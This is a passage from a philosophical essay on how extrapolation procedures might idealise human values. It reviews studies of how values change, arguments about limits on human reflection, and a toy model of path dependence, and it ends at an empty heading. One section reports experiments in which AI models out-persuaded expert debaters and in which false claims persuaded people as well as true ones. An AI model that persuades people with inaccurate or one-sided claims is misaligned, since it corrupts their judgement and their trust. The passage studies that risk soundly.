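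Christiano added that even the early steps involve values, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. This is easier to see in a group. If a village council postpones a vote on a new road until everyone has read the engineer's report, it will probably make a better-informed decision. But the council will also give more influence to villagers who find reports easy to read, and they may not be the ones who live beside the road.

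## What studies show about how people's values change

Researchers have measured people's opinions and values before and after a class, a weekend of discussion, a move to another country or the birth of a child, though nobody has run an extrapolation procedure on a person. Classes and discussions mostly give people facts and arguments, so they come closest to testing reflection. Moving abroad or having a child changes how people live and whom they live with, so studies of these events tell us more about self-development. Both kinds of study can show how much an experience changes people's opinions and values, how long the change lasts and whether people expect it. But they follow people for months or a few years under ordinary conditions, so they can't show what anyone would value with full information and a century to think.

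### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether a philosophy class changes what students do as well as what they say. Cokelet and Singer, a well-known critic of eating meat, expected students to buy less of it after the class. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors but report eating about as much.

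Researchers divided 1,332 students on four introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article arguing that people's enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals, then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could choose to watch a film containing footage of factory farms. The other group did the same with an article about giving to charity. About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

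The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger. In the meat group, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 per cent. The effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, and the drop seems to have come from many students buying slightly less meat.

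The trial had weaknesses. The assignment to groups was only partly random, and all the assistants who taught the meat classes were vegetarians who had chosen the topic. The researchers also gave every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant and found no difference between the groups. In each group, 10 per cent of those who used the voucher chose something without meat. But students used only a third of the vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a small effect.

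In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same three philosophers, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, repeated the study with 730 students and assistants who had a variety of diets. They report a rise from 37 to 54 per cent in agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical. Among the 113 students whose receipts they could obtain, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent. It hardly changed among 226 students who had not taken the class.

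This time only half the classes watched the film, which helps with the problem of the councillor and the sea wall. If the footage had changed students' opinions by making them more tender-hearted, opinions should have changed more in the classes that saw it. The study detected no such difference, which suggests that the article and the discussion were enough. The film may have had more effect on what students bought. Meat fell from 51 to 37 per cent of larger purchases among students who saw it, and from 50 to 47 per cent among those who didn't, a fall small enough to be chance. There were so few students in each half that this comparison is only suggestive.

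Opinions and purchases were also only loosely connected. In the first trial, the correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of purchases containing meat was only −0.13. In the second, among students who said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month, 32 per cent of larger purchases still contained meat, compared with 47 per cent for everyone else. Like Callard's feminist, some of these students may have changed their judgement without changing what they valued. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the opposite could also happen. A student might find ham less appealing after the class without changing her beliefs, which would be a small piece of self-development.

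It is less clear how long such changes last. In an experiment described by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, Jalil and co-authors taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the students' purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. A later paper from the same group, *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023), used more than 100,000 meal choices and found a fall of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. So an hour's teaching can have effects that last for years, although the students may have been partly motivated by their own health.

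### A weekend of discussion

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a deliberative poll called America in One Room. A deliberative poll measures what a representative sample of the public thinks before and after considering the issues carefully. In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend at a Dallas hotel discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They read briefing papers that advisers from different sides had checked for balance, talked in groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed. Before and after the discussions, they privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. Another 844 voters stayed at home and answered the same questions.

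Republicans and Democrats started out strongly opposed on 26 of the proposals. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the parties were significantly closer on 20 of them by the end of the weekend. Stanford News (2021) reported an earlier analysis that put the number at 19. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the harshest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The voters at home hardly changed their views. Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four topics, so the weekend doesn't seem simply to have pushed everyone towards one party.

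The discussion itself seems to have been important. In earlier deliberative polls that separated the effects of information and discussion, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. A participant who heard from someone across the table how a proposal would affect his family might learn a fact that mattered by her existing standards, or she might become more sympathetic to people like him. The questionnaires can't distinguish these effects, and the condition in CEV that people had grown up farther together is ambiguous in the same way.

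Ten months later, the participants' views had moved most of the way back to where they started, and once the researchers allowed for changes among the voters who had stayed at home, no clear effect on policy opinions remained. Yet a year after the weekend, just before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the voters at home favoured him by about 4. Fishkin and colleagues explain this by an increase in political engagement, which includes paying attention to campaigns and feeling that one's views are worth hearing. They inferred this from a statistical model rather than testing it by making only some people more engaged. If they are right, the participants lost most of their new opinions but kept a new disposition, which belongs with $D$ rather than $V$, so a weekend designed for reflection may have had its most durable effect through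 development.

Fishkin and colleagues don't regard the fading as a failure, because they think a public consultation should find out what people believe while the arguments are fresh, before they return to their usual friends and news. Designers of an extrapolation procedure would have to decide whether they agree. If a woman supports a proposal on Sunday afternoon and opposes it again the following July, she may have forgotten the reasons that persuaded her, or she may have since noticed something that nobody mentioned in Dallas.

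### Moving abroad, having a child and getting older

Psychologists usually study values over longer periods by asking people how important they find guiding principles such as security, achievement, tradition or the welfare of others, then asking the same people again some years later. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Milfont, Milojev and Sibley did this with nearly 4,000 New Zealanders over three years. People who had cared more than others about a value at the start mostly still did at the end, and the average changes were small.

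Larger upheavals can change people's values more. Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011) measured the values of people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. The migrants came to care more about security and the welfare of people in general, and less about power and achievement. A follow-up, *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (2013), found that their values later moved partway back. Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018) studied expectant parents and found that new mothers, but not new fathers, shifted towards values such as security, conformity and tradition.

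But people who move abroad or join the police may already have had unusual values. Bardi and colleagues (2014) examined this by following police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values suited their new lives from early on. Further change towards the values of the new setting was clearest among the migrants, whose circumstances had changed most. Pettigrew's example of Aneri, whose values would adapt to police work, is therefore possible but perhaps not typical, because the people whom police work would change most may seldom apply.

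These studies can't establish whether reflection changes people more quickly and development more deeply, because the students and the Dallas participants rated particular practices and policies, whereas the migrants and mothers rated broad values. Someone can change her mind about a visa rule in an afternoon without caring any more or less about security. People also learn facts from life events, as when a new mother becomes attached to her baby but also finds out what childcare costs, so not everything that changes after a birth is development. The studies show that a few hours of argument can shift opinions on particular issues by several percentage points or more, and that broad values usually shift slowly unless a large part of someone's life changes too.

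### How well people foresee their own changes

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 to find out whether people know how much they will change. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported, so 30-year-olds, for example, expected to change less than 40-year-olds said they had. In a smaller experiment, people would pay on average $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

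This design compares different people, so part of the gap could come from faulty memory. A 40-year-old who likes to think she has matured may exaggerate how different she was at 30. The researchers checked the personality results against a survey that had measured the same people twice, about ten years apart, and found that the remembered changes were about as large as the measured ones. They had no similar check for values.

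If the finding holds for values too, it weakens some of the safeguards discussed in the previous section. A person who commits to staying within a certain distance of her present values, as Gandhi might with his oath, will probably choose that distance assuming she has nearly finished changing. She may make it so small that it rules out the ordinary changes of her next ten years. She might want to prevent those changes even if she could foresee them, so her mistake doesn't show that the limit is wrong. But a procedure that relied on her forecast would start from an underestimate of how much she was going to change anyway.

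### When reasoning follows interest

The argument that reflection is enough depends on people applying their standards fairly to the facts. They may do so less well when the answer would require them to give something up. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian tested one such case in 2011 by giving people descriptions of a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea, only some of which mentioned that local people ate the animal. Readers who learnt that it was food thought it less capable of suffering and showed less moral concern for it. It made no difference whether the description said that people killed the animals or that the animals died naturally.

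The tree kangaroo feels just as much whether or not someone eats it. The readers might have agreed if asked, and still let the word "food" influence their estimate of how much it feels. They had no plans to eat tree kangaroo, so this experiment shows the effect of categorizing an animal as food more than the effect of appetite. In an earlier experiment that involved appetite more directly (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), people who had just eaten dried beef expressed less moral concern for animals, and for cows in particular, than people who had just eaten nuts.

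This kind of change can look like reflection, because the person seems to apply a standard she already holds, that suffering matters, to a belief about how much an animal suffers. The problem is that she formed the belief because it was convenient, and more evidence may not correct it if she weighs that evidence the same way. An AI could correct the belief directly in its model of her, but the real woman might resist this, as the stubborn Fred would.

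The meat trials show that argument can still change what people do even when the change is against their interests, since the students gave up some food that they presumably liked. But the charity group in the first trial read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries while other people are dying of poverty, and those students were less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid spending heavily on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest instead that the students may have realised how much they would have to give up, because the article counted ordinary restaurant meals as luxuries.

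### Reflecting with a persuasive machine

A person who thinks through her values with the help of an AI, as in Gloor's house by the lake, has a partner that can find any relevant fact and answer every objection. These abilities also make the AI very good at changing her mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured how persuasive AI is, with 6,923 people and 18,978 written conversations. The experiments compared leading AI models with members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The people whom the AIs and humans tried to persuade did not know which they were talking to.

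In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters had chosen the proposals, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's ratings by about 8 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did, and the AI shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, people could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

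The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that agree with this result, in which factual content did much more to persuade people than tailoring the message to them. Another team, however, found that tailoring helped considerably.

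People changed their views after the AI gave them facts and arguments, which seems to support counting the changes as reflection. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell which persuaders were misleading them. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had made things up was only 0.05. False claims were also linked to a feeling of having learnt a lot as strongly as true ones were. Someone persuaded by a false claim about hospital waiting times has applied her own standards to a mistaken belief, and correcting the mistake might change her mind back.

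Even if every claim had been true, the persuader would still have chosen which truths to mention, and an AI told to argue for a proposal has no reason to bring up the best facts against it. The test for reflection allows a person all the facts and plenty of time, but a rapid stream of one-sided claims provides neither. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's long, fast replies may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. If so, part of the change depended on conditions that a fair test of reflection would remove.

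How people feel about the conversation doesn't settle the matter either. People who talked to the AI about giving to charity rated it above the fundraisers for the strength of its arguments, how much it taught them and even its empathy. People who think an AI adviser helped them see clearly may be right, but they would probably feel the same if it had misled them.

Waiting to see whether a new opinion lasts is a more promising check, though it can't settle whether the opinion came from reflection. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared. But the opinions people formed in Dallas, during a weekend with balanced materials and opposing experts, faded too, so an opinion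 that fades may still have come from reflection. A lasting opinion isn't proof of reflection either, since a person who talked to the same adviser every day might keep her new opinions only because the adviser kept renewing them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations.

An AI may still be able to help someone reflect. Some of the models' claims were more accurate than those of the human persuaders, and an adviser with no side to argue could present the strongest case for each view, answer slowly and leave the person alone for a week before asking what she thought. But she would have trouble telling this adviser from one that was subtly arguing for a position. Whoever builds the procedure would need to check both the claims the adviser makes and those it leaves out.

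## Whether human reflection has an upper limit

Even an honest, impartial adviser may eventually be unable to improve a person's understanding of her values. Suppose a woman spends a century in Gloor's house by the lake and changes her mind about nothing important in the last forty years. She may have found the best possible view of her values, or there may be a better one that no human could reach by thinking. In the second case, human reflection has an upper limit, beyond which more time and information would not improve her judgement unless her mind itself changed.

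A shortage of time, memory or attention can look like an upper limit on human reflection. A man who compares the pension rules of thirty countries may lose track at the ninth, but a notebook would solve the problem. An extrapolation procedure could give its model of him as much time and memory as he wanted without changing how he judges.

The other is a resting point, where a person sees nothing left to revise. Schwitzgebel, one of the philosophers behind the meat trials, imagines a people called the Knobheads, who grow bony knobs on their foreheads from age five. One child in twenty never grows a knob, and the Knobheads kill these children. Their philosophers know the moral principles that count against the killing, but the Knobheads are so attached to knobs that they adjust any principle that conflicts with the practice. They have stopped well below any ceiling, since they already understand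 the arguments that ought to change their minds. A stubborn critic or a different upbringing might move them, but neither these nor a notebook would help someone who had reached a real ceiling.

### Can people understand anything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human reflection has no upper limit, because people are "universal explainers". Physics Today's review of the book describes good explanations, in Deutsch's sense, as conjectures about the world that are hard to alter without losing their power to explain. He thinks the reasoning that finds them is not unique to humans. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, he concludes that people can explain anything that can be explained, and that an AI would also be a universal explainer, with no qualitative advantage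 over people.

The argument relies on an analogy with computers. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a short list of rules. Some of these machines are universal. With the right program, enough tape and enough time, they can compute anything that any other computer can, including a modern one, which is only faster. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by a supporter, argues that if a program can imitate everything a physical object does, then only memory and speed limit what a person can work out, and people can always add more of both.

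Deutsch therefore thinks that if a superior mind merely has more memory and speed, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it has something that no amount of memory and speed could supply, he thinks that believing in it is like believing in the supernatural. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* replies that it is more scientific to believe in a ceiling on human understanding, because natural selection designed humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. The article also cites the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that chimpanzees cannot understand quantum mechanics. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because people can do things that natural selection didn't design them to do, such as long division.

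Readers on LessWrong raised better objections. A truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which nobody has. People also can't wipe their brains and load new programs, so some of the brain's fixed structure may limit what they can think. Someone who can keep only a few ideas in mind at once may be unable to consider a theory that requires keeping thirty in mind.

Deutsch's supporters can answer that she should write the thirty ideas down. But a person can carry out steps on paper without being able to judge the conclusion. One of the readers gives the example of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. With an endless notebook and endless time, he could probably compute it for 5 and 5, but this would have little to do with understanding the answer. Another points out that a kindergartner could learn every symbol manipulation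 needed for Boolean logic without having any idea why she was doing it. If she forgot a rule, she couldn't work it out again.

The difference between computing and judging is especially important for values. In the notation used earlier, a person with dispositions and abilities $D$ might work out on paper what a mind with different dispositions $D'$ would conclude, $R_{D'}(K, V)$, but she would still have to use $D$ to decide what to make of that conclusion. Carlsmith could spend a billion years simulating galaxy Joe with a pencil and end up with a complete record of how galaxy Joe came to prefer mirrored machines to happy puppies. He might check every line, find no mistake, and still see nothing good about mirrored machines. Universality may give people access to the results of another mind's self-development without giving them the ability to appreciate those results.

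People's past success at explaining things is not strong evidence for Deutsch's view either. As a participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* observes, if there were something humans couldn't think of, they wouldn't notice.

### Dividing a hard question into easy ones

Paul Christiano, who recommended idealising people in small steps, has also suggested how ordinary people might match the reasoning of a much greater mind. A woman receives a question and has only a few minutes to answer it. She may send smaller questions to other people, or to copies of herself, and they may send still smaller ones to others. She writes her answer when theirs come back. If everyone sends out three questions and there are twenty layers of helpers below her, the number of people involved is

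$$1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{20} = \frac{3^{21} - 1}{2} \approx 5.2 \text{ billion}.$$

Together they put about 100,000 years of thought into one answer, though each works for only ten minutes.

Christiano conjectures that people may already be above a threshold of ability. They can split up a question, follow instructions and combine answers, so perhaps enough of them could reproduce any reasoning, much as a computer does every calculation with large numbers of simple switches. If he is right, reflection alone could go as far as any mind could, since this method would not require changing anyone's dispositions.

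Some questions are easier to divide than others. If Hanna asked whether the convent would suit her, her helpers could find out what the nuns eat, how often they see their families, and what women who left say they regretted, but somebody would still have to turn these answers into a verdict. None of the five billion helpers has had time to acquire a nun's feeling for silence, and a report describing it would help Hanna no more than questioning a thousand simulated nuns would. Since each helper sees only a small piece of the argument, they might all do their parts correctly and together reach a conclusion that none of them could assess.

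### Minds that are closed to some truths

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human understanding has a limit. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, and humans some things that monkeys can't, but McGinn sees no guarantee that humans can grasp everything. Closure does not make a property unreal or miraculous, since electrons exist whether or not monkeys can form the concept of one. A mind can also notice a problem whose solution is closed to it, and McGinn suggests that we may be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity.

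His example is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but he argues that humans will never grasp what that property is. We can observe our experiences by looking inward, but not how they depend on the brain.

Part of McGinn's argument applies to values, though he was not writing about them. He holds that people can form concepts only of kinds of experience they have themselves. On this view, a man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. Suppose a quarry wants to blast near a cave, and the noise would make echolocation useless there for a month. A planning officer has to weigh this against forty jobs. She knows what it is like to lose a job, but another year of reflection wouldn't help her grasp what the bats would lose.

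Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. Someone may have a true theory without being able to grasp it intuitively. Physicists have equations that accurately describe how subatomic particles behave, although nobody finds it natural that a particle can be in two places at once. In a later paper with the physicist Taner Edis, Vlerick and Boudry use the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, although they probably can't picture it as they picture a cube. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that McGinn's bewilderment about consciousness is no evidence that a true theory is out of reach.

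This reply is strong in science, where people can test a theory against instrument readings even if it bewilders them. But no instrument can measure whether mirrored machines are better than puppies. On the view that a person's good depends on what she would endorse, the theory has to make sense to her, because otherwise it is hard to see what her endorsement would mean.

Even so, people can sometimes make moral judgements about differences they can't feel. Hardly anyone can feel the difference between a flood that kills 10,000 people and one that kills 20,000, but almost everyone can judge that the second is much worse. They use arithmetic, starting from the death of one person, which they do understand. The planning officer might similarly measure how far the bats fly to avoid the noise and compare this with what they do to avoid hunger. A limit on what people can imagine therefore limits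 what they can judge only when no chain of comparisons leads back to something they already know how to value.

### Familiar values in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, worries that human judgement may fail even when people understand the question. Machine learning systems often work well on cases like those in their training and badly on very different ones, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People acquired their values in a narrow range of situations, and a powerful AI could put them in very different ones so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. Their value judgements might then be more or less random.

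Suppose a woman could make ten thousand copies of herself the night before an election. She has firm views about fairness and about one person having one vote, but she formed them in a world where nobody could do this. She may answer confidently that every copy should vote, yet she might have said the opposite just as confidently if an irrelevant detail, such as the copies' hats, had been different. Thinking longer will help if her values contain something that bears on copies, but otherwise it will only make her better at defending whichever answer came to her first.

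Dai also suspects that people are not yet clever enough to answer some philosophical questions. When he and Carlsmith discussed whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, Carlsmith pointed out that believers in such facts have hardly any account of how people could know about them. Dai took this as only weak evidence against the facts, because there may be a good account that humans are not smart enough to have found. This reasoning can excuse the failures of almost any theory, so it calls for caution. But people would also fail for a long time to answer a question that was beyond their ability, so it is difficult for them to tell whether a question has no answer or has one they cannot find.

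### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Experiments can at least test how steady trained judgement is. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a heavy man in front of the boxcar. People usually condemn the shove whichever case they read first. Those who read Push first tend to condemn flipping the switch as well, while those who read Switch first are more willing to accept it.

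Among the philosophers, 54 per cent rated the two cases as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 73 per cent did so when Push came first. Academics in other subjects shifted by about the same amount, from 55 to 71 per cent.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that he and Cushman then asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing a death as a side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62 per cent endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. The gap widened to 70 per cent against 28 when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about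 whether a drunk driver who kills a girl is worse than one who hits a tree. Among those with doctorates who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. Schwitzgebel suspects that philosophers' skill lay largely in finding principles to justify judgements that the order had already influenced.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether the philosophers had simply answered too quickly. They studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These people spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49 seconds for the others.

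The extra time did not detectably reduce the order effect. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people on average rated flipping the switch 3.2 when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions about such cases shifted as much as the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two boxcar cases equally when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did so when it came second.

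Wording had an even larger effect. People had to choose between saving some lives for sure and gambling on saving everyone. When the options described how many people would die, 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32 per cent did so when equivalent options described how many would be saved. But the study did not confirm the earlier result about principles. 59 per cent of the philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first, and 62 per cent after reading it second.

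A later experiment had slightly more favorable results for philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) presented moral philosophers and laypeople with five cases, each with wording designed to sway them. Overall, the wording influenced both groups. The effect on philosophers was smaller, but the difference could have been due to chance. In a case about diverting a shark, laypeople agreed more when the question mentioned the five swimmers who would be saved than when it mentioned the fisherman who would be killed, while philosophers showed no significant shift. But when Schwitzgebel asked about the statistics, Wiegmann acknowledged that the result for laypeople would no longer be significant after correcting for testing several cases.

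These experiments are poor evidence that human reflection has an upper limit. A minute and a half is a very short time to reflect, and anyone who knows about the effect can read the cases in both orders. The experiments do show that years of training need not make someone's intuitive judgements more stable, and that brief reflection may not either. A philosopher who discovers that her verdict on Switch depends on what she read first still has to decide which verdict to keep. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested telling philosophers about the effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might help, but it might also enlarge the effect by strengthening their wish to be consistent. Even if their answers became stable, they might be wrong.

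### Whether groups and culture raise the limit

McGinn compares single minds, but most human understanding depends on many people. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) argues that writing, mathematics, computers and other people extend what anyone can think, and that there is no obvious limit to how these aids can be combined. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the Higgs boson's discovery, but physicists collectively do. Boudry and colleagues therefore want anyone who believes in a permanent mystery to show that no combination of these aids would bring people closer to solving it. They also doubt that people would ever reach a point where they could learn no more. Inquiry might only slow down as each advance required more resources, and an extrapolation procedure could compensate by running its model for longer.

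Culture extends moral understanding too. Until the 1970s there was no common term for sexual harassment, and many women who experienced it had trouble explaining what was wrong with it, even to themselves. The difficulty came from lacking a concept rather than from a limit of the individual mind. The women worked out the concept by talking to one another, and a schoolchild can now learn it in an afternoon.

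Just adding more people is less useful. Suppose a moral case has a right answer, and each of seven judges has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time. But if reading Push first misleads 60 per cent of people, and all seven judges read it first, a majority will be wrong about 71 per cent of the time, which is worse than one judge would do. Giving some judges the cases in the other order would show that order matters, but not which order misleads. The five billion people in Christiano's scheme would have the same problem if they were all copies of one woman, because they would share her blind spots.

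An AI could have different blind spots from people. It might reduce an argument of a million steps to a few that a person can follow, or find a comparison between a strange case and one she knows how to judge. In a recent discussion of how AIs could help with philosophy, one suggestion was that they should seek reflective equilibrium, as humans do. A critic replied that it may be a mistake to define the task by this method. An AI that reasons as people do may have the same limits, and one that reasons differently might get further. But if it reached a conclusion that no human could grasp, people would have to trust it, and the experiments on AI persuasion suggest that how convinced they felt would be a poor guide to whether it was right.

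### Changing the mind that judges

These arguments leave open whether human judgement about values has an upper limit. Deutsch and Christiano make it plausible that people could follow any argument step by step, but not that they could judge where it leads. McGinn and Dai give reasons to expect that people will sometimes be unable to judge, but they don't show that better concepts or cleverer comparisons would never help.

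The consequence for extrapolation can still be stated as a conditional. Let $S_D$ be the set of all beliefs and values that a person with dispositions and abilities $D$ could reach and understand, given unlimited time, information and help. Reflection alone can only produce results in $S_D$. If some better view $(K^*, V^*)$ lies outside that set, repeating $R_D$ will never reach it. The procedure can stop inside $S_D$, or it can replace $D$ with some $D'$ for which

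$$(K^*, V^*) \in S_{D'}.$$

If there is a ceiling, going beyond it requires self-development, perhaps of a kind no human being has undergone. That doesn't mean anyone should do so. The person can't understand $(K^*, V^*)$ beforehand, so she can't compare it with her present view. She would be relying on the method, as Bill relied on his music teacher, but without any earlier students to ask.

R. Scott Bakker, a novelist who also writes about philosophy and the brain, gives a reason to stop. In *Crash Space* he argues that people get by on mental shortcuts, which respond to a few cues and work only while everything behind those cues stays the same. For example, a mother can tell from her son's voice on the telephone that he is hiding something. She doesn't know how she does it, and it works because his voice and her ear are both much as they were last year. If he has had his voice altered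 so that he always sounds cheerful, she will still draw the usual conclusion from his tone, but his tone will no longer show how he feels. Bakker uses "crash space" for situations like this, where people's shortcuts seem to fit the problem but don't work.

Bakker thinks that changing people's surroundings can produce some crash spaces, but that changing the people themselves alters their relation to every situation at once. Even the apparently harmless ability to erase painful memories might be disastrous. A person who had forgotten every humiliation might no longer be able to tell when she was humiliating someone else. If Bakker is right, a procedure that changes $D$ to get past the ceiling may damage the judgement it was meant to improve. One reader of Carlsmith's essay said he would trust a wiser version of himself who stayed within the bounds of human evolution, but expected one outside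 them to end up in crash space.

Bakker's argument would be implausible if it applied to every change in a mind. Learning to read changes how people remember and pay attention, and few would say it has ruined their judgement. But children learn to read over several years, among adults who can already read and notice when something goes wrong. By contrast, nobody has been through the changes that might take a mind past the human ceiling. Leaving people unchanged is also unsafe if their surroundings change enough, because they would then be in the situation that worries Dai.

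A cautious designer could change one thing at a time, for example by giving a modelled woman a slightly better memory, leaving her in her own town and checking whether she still judged her neighbours' quarrels sensibly. This would catch some of the damage that Bakker fears. But the better memory is meant to help her judge questions that nobody in the town can follow, and sensible judgements about local quarrels would be only weak evidence that she was answering those questions correctly.

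## Whether different paths lead to the same values

If a designer changes a modelled person one step at a time, the person's final values might depend on the order of the steps, which is called path dependence. For example, if she gives a modelled man better information and then helps him become less jealous, he might end up with different values than if she took the same steps in the opposite order. Whether different people would end up with the same values is a separate question. Each person might end up with one set of values regardless of the order, but that set might differ from person to person. Or everyone might share the same wide range of possible final values, and an accident early in the extrapolation might matter more than whose values it started from.

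### Two values and one illness

A small model illustrates path dependence, in which the order of steps could affect the values a person ends up with. Its numbers are invented, so it is not evidence that real people are like this. Petra runs a small firm and sometimes has to choose between treating job applicants fairly and helping her relatives. She gives fairness a weight of 0.6 and loyalty a weight of 0.4. When she reflects, she resolves the conflict by giving all the weight to whichever value has more. At some point she falls ill and her cousins look after her for months, which moves 0.3 of the weight from fairness to loyalty.

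If she reflects before the illness and again after it, her weights for fairness and loyalty change like this:

$$(0.6,\ 0.4) \xrightarrow{\text{reflection}} (1,\ 0) \xrightarrow{\text{illness}} (0.7,\ 0.3) \xrightarrow{\text{reflection}} (1,\ 0)$$

If the illness comes first, she ends up at the opposite extreme:

$$(0.6,\ 0.4) \xrightarrow{\text{illness}} (0.3,\ 0.7) \xrightarrow{\text{reflection}} (0,\ 1)$$

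Both Petras had the same illness and used the same rule, and further reflection wouldn't change either of them. One would turn down a cousin who was the second-best applicant, and the other would hire him.

Reflecting early makes Petra's values harder to change. At the start, any experience that shifted slightly more than 0.1 of the weight would make loyalty the heavier value. Once she has reflected, the shift would have to be more than 0.5. Two illnesses in a row would be enough, bringing her to (0.4, 0.6), but if she reflected after each one, she would return to (1, 0) both times.

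The result also depends on the rule for reflection, and few people resolve a conflict by dropping the weaker value. If reflection left Petra's weights alone, she would finish at (0.3, 0.7) in either order. If each round of reflection moved her halfway towards equal weights, she would approach (0.5, 0.5) from any starting point, and the illness would have no lasting effect. Her final values depend on the path only when the rule gives all the weight to whichever value is slightly stronger. Nobody knows which rule human reflection most resembles. The philosophers whose principles shifted with the order of the boxcar cases behaved a little like Petra, but the later experiment did not find that shift.

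### The order of arguments

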